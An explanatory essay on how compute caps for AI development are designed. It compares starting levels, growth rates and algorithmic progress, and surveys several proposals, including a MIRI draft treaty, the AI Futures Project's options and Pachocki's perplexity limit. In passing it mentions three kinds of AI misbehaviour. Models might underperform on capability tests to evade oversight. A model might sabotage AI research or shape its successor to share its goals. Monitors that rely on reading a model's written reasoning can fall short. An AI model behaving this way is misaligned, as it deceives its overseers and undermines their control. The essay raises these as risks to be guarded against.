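# How the starting level and the tightening of compute limits affect AI risk over time

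## What a compute schedule is and what it is meant to change

A compute schedule sets how much computing work or capacity AI developers may use, and for which purposes, at each date throughout a restriction. It is meant to lower the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, usually defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI systems. The simplest schedules consist of a starting limit and the rate at which it then rises or falls. A limit that starts low and stays constant can allow about as much total compute over two years as one that starts high and falls, but the compute becomes available at different times, when AI systems have different abilities and safety researchers know different amounts.

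The subject became practical in 2026, when more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "pacing", or deliberately slowing the arrival of more capable AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded with draft rules in *How to pace the US frontier*. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, then argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing capability gains so that risk prevention could keep up. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits that developers would not cross until they could monitor their models better, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Not all of these proposals limit compute. Amodei prefers thresholds on capability, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*,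 whereas *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of compute used to make models more capable.

### Compute and its uses

"Compute" can mean either hardware, mainly the specialised chips in data centres, or the amount of calculation the hardware performs. Engineers measure the calculation in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, and rate a chip by how many it can do per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) compares the total to the distance a car has travelled and the chip's rating to the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at 312 trillion operations a second. Ten thousand of these chips at full speed would take a little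 over five weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP, a threshold used in European law.

An AI company spends its compute in three ways, in the account that the economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives:

- It serves customers, running finished models to answer questions or write code. The technical name for running a finished model is inference.
- It does capability research, which covers training stronger models and running the experiments that find better methods.
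- It does safety research: making models pursue the goals their developers intend, working out what happens inside them, and testing them.

Answering a single customer query takes very little compute next to a training run, but Pistillo and colleagues point out that for a widely used model the answers can add up to far more compute than the training did. Companies do not publish audited accounts of the split. To show what such an account might look like, Larsen and Dean fill in a specimen form with made-up figures of 64 percent for capability research, 19 percent for customers, 7 percent for idle machines and 4 percent for research that does little to raise capabilities.

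The split matters because a limit on all of a company's chips restricts all three uses, including safety research, while a limit on capability research alone frees chips for the other two. So a schedule has to specify which use it restricts, and somebody has to check that the company complies. Checking would be hard if, as the AI Futures Project expects, most research mixes safety and capability work, because a regulator would struggle to separate the two.

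### Why regulators reach for compute

Building an AI system takes data, algorithms, compute and skilled people to combine them. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for governing compute on this difference. Outsiders can detect large clusters by their power use and size, sellers can refuse to supply a buyer, inspectors can count chips and operations, and a handful of firms dominate the design and manufacture of the most advanced hardware. The policies it discusses include changing the overall pace of AI progress and enforcing caps through physical limits on the connections between chips, though Sastry, Heim and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of the policies would be desirable. The paper also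 lists weak points in this approach: better algorithms and hardware, dangerous specialised models that need little compute, and the incentive to smuggle or evade.

Most existing rules impose duties on developers who pass a compute threshold but don't stop them from passing it. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must evaluate it, secure it and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it on taking office in 2025. The US introduced an actual limit in November 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, the Commerce Department now requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 Nvidia H100s.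 The rule is meant to limit China's access to compute rather than to prevent catastrophe, and it is unclear whether the department will enforce it, but it is an example of a government restricting compute by counting chips.

### Starting level and growth rate

The simplest schedule that can loosen, tighten or stay fixed is an exponential:

C(t) = C0·e^(gt)

Here C(t) is the compute allowed t years after the restriction begins, C0 is the amount allowed on the first day, and g is the growth rate of the cap. The cap loosens if g is positive, stays constant if g is zero, and tightens if g is negative. The initial stringency is the gap between C0 and the compute developers would have used without the restriction. More complicated schedules combine several periods in sequence, each with its own constant growth rate. A complete pause on capability research is the special case C0 = 0, in which the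 cap stays at zero whatever the growth rate.

Three example caps limit the largest training run, starting when the largest unrestricted run would use 100 units of compute. The flat cap stays at 50. The rising cap starts at 50 and doubles every year. The falling cap starts at 100, so it restricts nothing at first, and halves every year. After one year, the flat and falling caps are both at 50. After two years, the flat cap is at 50, the rising cap at 200 and the falling cap at 25. Over the two years, the flat and falling caps allow nearly the same total, 100 and 108 unit-years respectively, but the falling cap allows more of it early.

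A cap's effect also depends on how much compute developers would use without it. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that the compute behind leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At fourfold growth, the unrestricted run goes from 100 units to 1,600 in two years. The rising cap goes from 50 units to 200 over the same period, or from half the unrestricted level to an eighth of it. A cap can therefore rise every year and still restrict developers more, relative to what they would otherwise do. To catch up with the unrestricted level and stop having an effect, it has to grow faster than that level does.

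A cap set at a constant share of a company's compute grows as fast as that compute, though the percentage doesn't show it. Gan writes a company's total compute as K0·e^(Gt), and in his scenario it doubles every six months. A cap at a constant share s of that total is a schedule with C0 = s·K0 and g = G, so the permitted compute quadruples every year. A company that cut capability research from 64 percent of its compute to 15 percent would be back at the old absolute amount in a little over a year.

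### Why a fixed cap loosens

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability, and it works against any limit written in FLOP. Effective compute puts the two together: it is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some reference date. If algorithms improve at a steady rate a, the effective compute that a schedule allows is

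E(t) = C0·e^((g + a)t)

If g is zero, the exponent is still positive, so a cap fixed in FLOP permits more capable models every year. To hold capability constant, the cap must tighten at the rate of algorithmic progress (g = −a). Heim and Koessler make the same point about regulatory thresholds, which stay tied to one level of capability only if regulators lower them as fast as algorithms improve.

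Suppose, for simplicity, that the compute needed for a given capability halves each year. After two years, the flat cap of 50 units allows as much capability as 200 units would have at the start, and the rising cap allows as much as 800. The falling cap, now at 25 units, still allows as much as 100. It is the only schedule that holds capability constant, and also the only one that required no cut in compute on the first day. The comparison would change with a different rate of progress, or if the cap itself slowed the discovery of better algorithms, which the formula assumes it does not.

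Regulators can't simply write the law in terms of effective compute instead, because its value depends on the performance test used, and researchers haven't agreed on one. They also haven't agreed on when to apply the test, which matters because improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, by estimates that Heim and Koessler cite. Heim and Koessler advise against using effective compute for regulation at present. Inspectors are therefore left counting FLOP and chips, even though the danger depends on what developers manage to do with them.

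### Putting a number on the danger

Analysts who compare schedules borrow a tool from the study of accidents and mortality. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding the hazard rate up over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of a catastrophe at some point in the period is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because the later months add risk only if the earlier ones passed safely.

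The correction matters mainly at high levels. The AI Futures Project offers an example in which AI development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of an AI takeover, and a well-run limit on risk lowers that to about 40 percent. The cumulative hazard falls by nearly two thirds, from 1.39 to 0.51, while the probability falls by less than half. Both percentages are the group's illustrative judgments, not measurements. Hazards also add up across companies. If three companies each separately ran a 1 percent monthly hazard, the cumulative hazard over a year would be 0.36 and the probability would be about 30 percent.

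These probabilities are hard to interpret without knowing what period each one covers. A limit that only delays a dangerous model from 2028 to 2031 looks excellent if risk is counted through 2030 and nearly useless if it is counted through 2100. Gan counts danger only during the "takeoff period", from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and so assumes that the danger ends there. He compares the 75 percent figure with a forecasting team's 25 percent for an AI takeover by 2100 and with medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. These estimates differ partly because people disagree about AI, and partly because the estimates cover different periods and the 75 percent figure assumes that a full-speed takeoff happens.

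The inputs are also uncertain, so "expected risk" has to be an average over them, taken after each hazard is converted to a probability. If a schedule's cumulative hazard is equally likely to be 0.1 or 2, the probability of catastrophe is about 10 percent in the first case and 86 percent in the second, and the expected risk is their average, 48 percent. Averaging the hazards first would wrongly give 65 percent. Using a single best guess for each input can cause the same kind of error.

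### From allowed compute to catastrophe

A limit on chips affects the hazard rate only indirectly, through several factors that can each weaken or reverse the effect. The first is capability. More training compute lowers a model's loss (its prediction error), and lower loss tends to go with more ability, but Heim and Koessler stress that both relationships are imperfect and that abilities can seem to jump. Each step up in capability also takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took, so a developer that gives up a large share of its compute loses less capability than that share suggests, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* Models can also do AI research, so a capability gain today speeds up the next one.

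How much danger a more capable AI system creates depends on safeguards, on who wants to misuse it and on how well society can absorb a failure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to treating AI risk as having fixed odds, because developers and governments can change them. In Gan's model, hazard rises with capability, and it comes partly from running an AI system and partly from moving to a stronger one. Slowing down therefore doesn't automatically lower the hazard. Extra months help if safety researchers use them to make later systems safer, but Gan states plainly that nobody has measured how much hazard that research removes.

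Rivals limit how many months a cap can add. If the capped companies are in the lead, each month of delay lets the others close in, and a catastrophe caused by a rival is just as bad as one caused by a capped company. But slowing the leaders may also slow their followers, at least partly, because followers learn from them. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods.

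The last part of a schedule is the end of the restriction. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns of a "software overhang". If a rule delays training runs but leaves researchers free to improve their methods, the unused improvements accumulate and can produce a sudden burst of progress once training resumes. Chips can accumulate too. If the flat cap in the earlier example had ended after two years, and developers had kept buying hardware at the old pace, the largest run could have jumped from 50 units to 1,600 while also using two years of algorithmic improvements.

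## The schedules that have been proposed

Existing proposals differ first in what they limit. Some cap the size of a training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes such a cap in a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a 2023 blog post, proposes a cap that rises every year. Other proposals govern what companies do with their compute, including the AI Futures Project's four options and the cap and tax on research that Calero describes in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants to limit how good models get, regardless of how much compute went into them.

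| Proposal | What it limits | Starting level | Path over time | Who adjusts it, and on what evidence | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training runs, AI research and unmonitored chip clusters | 10^24 FLOP a run; 16 H100s a cluster | Flat by default | A technical body, from tests of monitored models; the US and China hold vetoes | When alignment research has years of proven success, possibly after decades |
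| *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* | The largest training run, adjusted for better algorithms | 10^24 FLOP in 2022 | Up 58 percent a year | Nobody; it follows a timetable | In 2050 |
| AI Futures Project: pause | All capability research | Zero | Flat | Government | When a rule that allows training is ready |
| AI Futures Project: floors | Share of compute left for capability research | 5 percent | Constant share of a growing total | Government, from capability tests | No date; looser if China is about to overtake |
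| AI Futures Project: lag | Models that AI research may use | Models at least nine months old | Follows the frontier | Government, from capability tests | As above |
| AI Futures Project: risk ceiling | Each company's monthly risk | About 1 percent | Depends on each company's safety case | Government, from outside assessors' estimates | As above |
| Calero | Each company's yearly research compute | No figure | Can rise, at an adjustable rate | A central body or automatic triggers | When more preparation no longer helps |
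| Pachocki | Perplexity and other measures of capability | No figure | A step up at each safety milestone | Developers jointly, from progress in monitoring | Not specified |

Most of these numbers are guesses, and Scher and colleagues say that theirs are. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP doesn't belong in the table because it triggers legal duties rather than limiting training.

### Fixed caps on training

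The MIRI draft is the strictest proposal and by far the most detailed. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, but could add no more than 10^23 FLOP of training to any of them. The coalition could make exceptions for safety tests, self-driving cars and medical technology.

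This cap starts well below the compute that companies already use in training runs. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and a run at the limit would cost only about a million dollars. Arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

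MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the group's proposed cap starts so low. Nobody knows how much training would produce superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The group would rather set the cap too low and lose useful AI than set it too high, because then the world could lose everything. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. It also expects one or two years to pass before any such treaty takes effect. It uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, so by then a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes three to nine times as much compute today. That is around the level of DeepSeek-R1, which makes the cap less severe than it first appears.

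MIRI would prefer to limit capability directly, but developers can find out what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late. Anyone can calculate how much compute a run will use before it starts. MIRI admits that FLOP is only a rough measure of capability, and it calls its 10^24 FLOP limit a gamble that nobody can build superintelligence with that much compute and the methods that exist when the treaty begins.

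To keep a compute cap from loosening as algorithms improve, governments can either lower the cap each year or stop the improvement. Scher and colleagues propose stopping it by banning research that advances general AI. They call this "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they think a falling cap would become impossible to enforce. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the smallest cluster that inspectors have to watch shrinks at the same rate. A limit of 16 chips would have to fall below two within two years, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by an estimate they cite, which is roughly two years of ordinary progress. Enforcing the ban would mean monitoring people as well as chips, which they consider feasible because perhaps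 only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

If some people evade the ban, the compute thresholds have to change. A technical body would test models from monitored training runs, look for signs that methods are improving, and propose new thresholds. Its director could change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the treaty's executive council approved it. The United States and China would be the council's first members, each with a veto, so either could prevent a tighter threshold from lasting beyond the thirty days.

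The limit on clusters helps enforce the limit on training. Anyone with more than 16 H100s, a set that cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a declared and monitored facility. Running at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. An owner outside the monitoring system could reach the lower threshold fairly easily but would struggle to reach the upper one. Very few individuals own that many chips, so the rule would not affect hobbyists.

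One reader objected that a limit of 16 H100s is far too low. The largest training runs use about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and haven't caused a catastrophe, and 16 H100s would need nearly 2,000 years to match them. The reader calculated that a cluster of 64 would need about 50 years even if algorithms became ten times better. The authors replied that the relevant ceiling is 10^24 FLOP, not 5 × 10^26, and that the reader had assumed half the speed an H100 can reach at low precision. By their figures, 64 H100s would reach that ceiling in six months.

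At root, the two sides disagree about whether a treaty should hold AI below the present frontier or only stop it from going further. The reader's argument also depends on the research ban, since a tenfold improvement in algorithms would take only about two years at the historical rate. I find nothing in the exchange that solves the separate problem of enforcing the limit.

Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find a cluster of 10,000 chips without much trouble, are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters of under 100 could be quite difficult to find. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters of 16 chips.

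The treaty would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest several tests for this, including whether alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) has a years-long record of solving problems, and whether there is an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence. They think a five-year halt might reduce risk substantially but might also be too short, and would rather prepare for a long halt that leaders could end early.

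Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, sets a much higher ceiling in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would cap training at 10^27 FLOP and the running of a finished system at 10^20 FLOP per second. A training cap alone would not stop a developer from making a finished model more powerful by running it with more compute. The second cap is equivalent to roughly 100,000 H100 chips, each rated at about 10^15 operations per second.

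### Caps that rise

An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so growth of 0.2 OOMs a year is 58 percent a year. The 2023 target starts at 10^24 FLOP in January 2022, the same figure as MIRI's cap, and reaches 6.3 × 10^24 in 2026, 10^25 in 2027 and about 4 × 10^29 in 2050. The compute used in the largest runs was growing about threefold a year when the post appeared.

The post was inspired by the 2°C target in climate policy. Its author wanted a number that people could support for different reasons and pursue through different policies, so the target has no enforcement plan or official justification. The author does argue that society needs five to ten years to adapt to a shock the size of ChatGPT, so faster growth would bring little benefit. The chosen rate is also roughly how fast training runs grew before AlexNet, the image-recognition model that set off the deep-learning boom in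 2012.

If negotiators set the first limit at whatever level companies have reached on the day of the talks, anyone who wants a looser limit gains by stalling. The author fixed the starting date in the past to remove that incentive, which puts the cap below models that already exist. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 after training it with an estimated 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would not have been legal until 2029. One commenter thought the target would fail for this reason, since every company without a model like GPT-4 would have to accept second-class status for six years.

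How fast this cap rises depends on what counts as compute. The author suggests multiplying a model's FLOP by the gain from any major algorithmic innovation, so that the target caps effective compute. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the cap on physical compute is then multiplied by 1.58/3, or 0.53, each year, a fall of almost half. In the notation used earlier, g + a is 0.46 and a is 1.10, so g is −0.64. Without the adjustment, effective compute would grow nearly fivefold a year. The author deliberately left the choice of measure out of the official wording, although it matters more than the 0.2 in the target's name.

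An argument about overhang in the comments also depends on what the cap counts. One commenter warned that a cap growing more slowly than computer hardware improves would leave a growing amount of unused capacity that somebody could exploit. Another replied that the cap doubles every 18 months, while chip density doubles every two years under Moore's law, its long-run trend. That reply works if the cap counts physical compute, but fails if the cap adjusts for algorithms and physical compute has to fall.

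The US government included rising allowances in a regulation in January 2025. The Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Framework would have let most countries each import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s in total through 2027. Companies that met its security requirements could have received larger allowances for their data centres, rising to about 320,000 H100s. The department announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the framework. The allowances would have controlled where advanced chips went without capping training in the United States, so they are an example of a quantity schedule rather than an attempt to slow AI everywhere.

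### Limits on how companies use compute

The AI Futures Project designed its four options for the US government to impose on American companies. It would begin with the one that takes the least preparation, a pause on making frontier models more capable. The government could enforce the pause by ordering companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers, which would leave none for training. Staff could still find cheaper ways to run existing models, and a company might generate training data in advance for use after the pause. The group regards the pause as a stopgap until a better rule is ready.

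The second option lets training continue on a small scale. Companies would spend at least 70 percent of their compute on outside customers and 25 percent on safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. Serving customers would keep revenue coming in. To stop companies from turning customer work into training, the group would bar them from buying AI-generated data or training on what customers send them.

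Because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, the group would make companies publish the code and results from their safety compute, unless outside auditors approve an exception. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then be paying for research that also benefits its competitors. But researchers may avoid experimenting on the company's best models for fear of revealing how they work, which could make their findings less useful. The group would therefore start the safety floor at around 5 percent, adjust the publication rules until they worked, and only then raise the floor to 25 percent.

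Auditors inside the companies would check the shares, and the government would test whether capabilities were growing more slowly and change the shares if they weren't. Companies could try to cheat by making their models underperform on the tests. The group thinks testers could probably detect this by training the models further on the test tasks to see what they can really do.

Five percent is a severe starting level, but in Gan's scenario a company that cut capability research from 64 percent of its compute to 5 percent would return to its original amount of capability compute in under two years. The published safety research would also advance capabilities, by as much as another 5 percent of compute under the group's modelling assumption.

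The third option lets AI research use any amount of compute, but only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. People would therefore have nine months to study a new model before it had a chance to sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. The public would probably get each model before the company could use it to speed up research. Companies would lose a great deal by using older models only if models improved enormously in nine months, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to oppose the rule. Auditors would need to examine what models were doing and decide which work counted as AI research.

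The AI Futures Project considers its fourth option the best, if the government could run it well. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how much existential risk each company was creating, and the government would set a ceiling, for example 1 percent a month. A company could stay under the ceiling by slowing down, choosing safer but more expensive methods, or withdrawing a model that misbehaved. Unlike the other options, which reward a company only for going slower, this one rewards it for reducing the risk and lets it go faster when it can show that doing so is safe.

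A monthly ceiling doesn't limit the total risk, however. With three companies each at 1 percent a month, the combined probability of catastrophe reaches 40 percent after 17 months, which matches the group's illustrative target. If the dangerous period lasted 30 months, the same ceiling would allow about 60 percent. Slowing down makes that period longer, so the ceiling would have to fall accordingly. The group points out that even 1 percent is enormously high by normal standards, since US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours.

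The estimates also depend on judgment. Companies would press assessors for low numbers, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. Compute shares are cruder but harder to abuse, because it is a matter of fact whether a company has used 70 percent of its compute to serve customers.

The group is confident that strict limits should begin at about the time AI fully automates software engineering, a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. Its members' median forecasts for this milestone range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strict limits would do good today, but all favour a moderate trial now. The United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. If China agreed to similar limits, the domestic rules could become an international agreement.

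Calero bases his proposal on a "critical window", the range of capability in which preparation does the most good. Researchers can best study a dangerous ability when models are close to having it, and by then AI can help with the work. A short pause before the window may only postpone it, so he wants restrictions that slow AI's progress through the window and that governments can adjust as they learn where it is.

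His main tool is a hard cap on the compute each company uses for research in a year. He chose research because it produces most algorithmic improvements, and because final training runs account for only about a tenth of research compute, a ratio he notes comes mainly from an estimate for one company in one year. Below the cap, he would add a tax that gets steeper as a company uses more compute. The cap is for dangers that might appear suddenly, such as losing control of an AI system, and the tax is for harms that grow gradually and give society time to adapt. A separate limit on single training runs would stop a company from using its whole yearly allowance on one model.

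The tax and the cap would also have different effects over time. As research compute becomes more valuable, companies will pay more tax to use it, so a constant tax rate slows them less each year. Calero sees some benefit in this because it releases part of the overhang, whereas a fixed cap lets the overhang build. The cap could also rise, either at a rate set by the government or for individual companies whose plans for managing faster progress are approved. The second option would give companies a commercial reason to invest in safety.

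Calero gives no figures for the cap or the tax. He suggests that a central body could set their path in advance and override it when necessary, or that automatic triggers could tighten them, for instance when AI makes researchers much more productive. He also warns that companies could split themselves up to get more allowances or label research as customer service, and that a cap on each company would restrict the leaders while others caught up.

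### Limits on capability

In September 2026, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan 2026, *Pacing consensus*). He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. His essay appeared three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

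In November Pachocki proposed measuring the limit by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A lower value means better predictions, and its logarithm is the loss that developers track during training. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that the loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki says that new abilities may appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, an extrapolated range. He doesn't know which abilities, and he isn't proposing that range as the limit.

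An advantage of limiting perplexity rather than FLOP is that regulators don't have to revise the limit as training methods improve. When developers can reach the same loss with less compute, the amount of compute they may use falls automatically. Developers can also forecast a large model's loss from smaller experiments, so they would have some idea beforehand whether a run would break the limit.

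Perplexity is hard to interpret as a measure of danger. MIRI argues that loss can't indicate danger until somebody connects it to real abilities, which is notoriously hard. Exame adds that companies test on different data, and that improvements made after the main training run can raise a model's abilities without changing the perplexity measured earlier. Those improvements can be large, and a limit on perplexity alone could miss them, so Pachocki would combine it with other measures.

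Pachocki's proposed limit would rise in steps. The industry would agree on a first limit and on the milestones developers must meet before exceeding it, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). One possible milestone is a new way to monitor AI that doesn't depend on reading its written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. If companies kept their word, the limit would stay in place until the safety research succeeded, whereas the 0.2 OOMs target raises the cap every January regardless of progress.

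Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supports the idea. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that he wants developers to agree on how to evaluate new models and challenge one another's safety arguments by the time the models are first used. He connects this to the White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. Amodei also favours thresholds on capability, but wants laws behind them. Pachocki has given neither a first limit nor a starting date, according to The Straits Times, so nobody can yet calculate how much his proposal would slow AI.

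## How the starting level and the growth rate set the time bought

Most of the proposals rest on a guess about how low the limit should start and how fast it should move. A short formula shows how many years each choice buys. Suppose AI becomes dangerous once somebody can train a model with effective compute D, measured with the algorithms that exist on the first day of the restriction. Suppose also that developers always train at the cap, and that algorithms improve at a steady rate a, whatever the cap does to research. Effective compute then starts at C0, grows at the rate a + g, and reaches D after

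T = ln(D/C0) / (a + g)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a is ln 3, or 1.10.

The starting level affects the wait only through its logarithm, so a cap that starts k times lower adds ln(k)/(a + g) years. With a fixed cap and threefold annual progress, each halving of the starting level adds about seven and a half months. The first halving removes far more compute than the tenth but adds the same amount of time.

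The cap's growth rate, g, is in the denominator, so changing it scales the whole wait. With threefold progress a year, a cap fixed at 10^24 FLOP delays a danger at 10^28 FLOP by 8.4 years. If the cap rose by 58 percent a year, as the 0.2 OOMs target allows when applied to physical compute, the delay would fall to 5.9 years. Tightening the cap lengthens the wait, which becomes very long as g approaches −a. At g = −a, capability stays constant and the denominator is zero, so only a cap that tightens at least that fast can postpone the danger indefinitely.

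### A low fixed cap against a high falling one

Two schedules with illustrative numbers show how the starting level and the growth rate trade off. One is a low fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, and the other is a high falling cap that starts at 10^26 FLOP and halves every year. Danger is assumed to begin at 10^28 FLOP.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Low fixed cap reaches D after | High falling cap reaches D after |
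|---|---|---|
| 2x | 13.3 years | Never |
| 3x | 8.4 years | 11.4 years |
| 4x | 6.6 years | 6.6 years |
| 6x | 5.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10x | 4.0 years | 2.9 years |
| 16x | 3.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 60x | 2.2 years | 1.4 years |

The schedules tie at 6.6 years because a cap that halves every year takes that long to fall from 10^26 to 10^24. The high falling cap allows more compute than the low fixed cap before then and less afterwards. The low fixed cap therefore delays danger longer if danger arrives within 6.6 years, and the high falling cap delays it longer if danger arrives later. This is true for any steady rate of algorithmic progress and any danger level D. The rate of progress that produces the tie depends on D, and is 2.8x a year if D is 10^27 and 8x if D is 10^30.

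The high falling cap is also more sensitive to errors in estimates of algorithmic progress. Its wait depends on the gap between the speed of progress and the speed of tightening, and a modest change in progress can change that gap greatly. If algorithms improve 6x a year instead of 3x, the low fixed cap's wait is 39 percent shorter and the high falling cap's is 63 percent shorter.

These waits overstate the delay a little because they run from the first day of the restriction, and developers without a cap would also have needed some time to reach D. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. A developer that started at 5 × 10^26, about the size of the largest runs so far, and grew at that pace would reach 10^28 in 1.1 years with threefold algorithmic progress and in 0.7 years with sixteenfold. Subtracting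 this time doesn't change which schedule delays developers most, but with sixteenfold progress, the high falling cap delays them by only a year and a half.

### How fast algorithms improve

Some estimates of *a* are below 4x, the value at which the answer in the example changes, and others are above it. The threefold figure that MIRI and many others use comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. For models up to 2023, the study covers pre-training, the main run in which a model learns from a large body of text.

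In December 2025 Ho and a new set of co-authors raised the central estimate to about sixfold. Models soon reach top marks on most public tests, which makes long-run comparisons hard. So Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that

capability = k·ln(training FLOP) + b

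where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To measure k separately from b, they needed models of different sizes that shared one training recipe. They had three such families, the twelve models in Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 series. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

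Because k is in the exponent, small errors in it matter a lot. The first two Llama families imply fivefold and fourfold progress, but Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold, and Ho and colleagues couldn't explain why. Their full range runs from 1x (no progress) to 50x. At 1x neither schedule in the example ever reaches D, while at 50x the low fixed cap lasts 2.4 years and the high falling cap lasts 1.4 years.

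MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the compute needed to match a capability falls once one model has reached it. Aaron Scher, who also co-wrote the draft treaty, took a dozen levels on an index of ten tests and, for each, fitted a trend line to the models that had reached it with record low compute. The required compute fell 16x a year on the median line and 57x on an average weighted by his own judgment. As a check, he compared two models from the Chinese developer Qwen. The newer one did better on tests, took about a tenth of the compute to train, and came out seven and a half months later, which works out to a fall of roughly 40x a year.

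Catching up to a level can be much faster than reaching it first, because followers know that the goal is possible and can use distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. Scher's method is also noisy, and his lines for single levels ranged from 2x to 30,000x a year. This is partly because a record can start with a model that used more compute than it needed. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho points out that GPT-5 roughly matched Grok 4 a month later with about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that one month gives a rate of more than 200 millionfold a year.

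A commenter argued that Scher's result depended on two models that had used unusually large amounts of compute. Scher removed them and got 16x and 44x, and the commenter withdrew the point. The commenter still thought the figures were too high, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on tests and newer models use more compute when they answer. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives Scher's overall guess as 20x, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2x and 200x.

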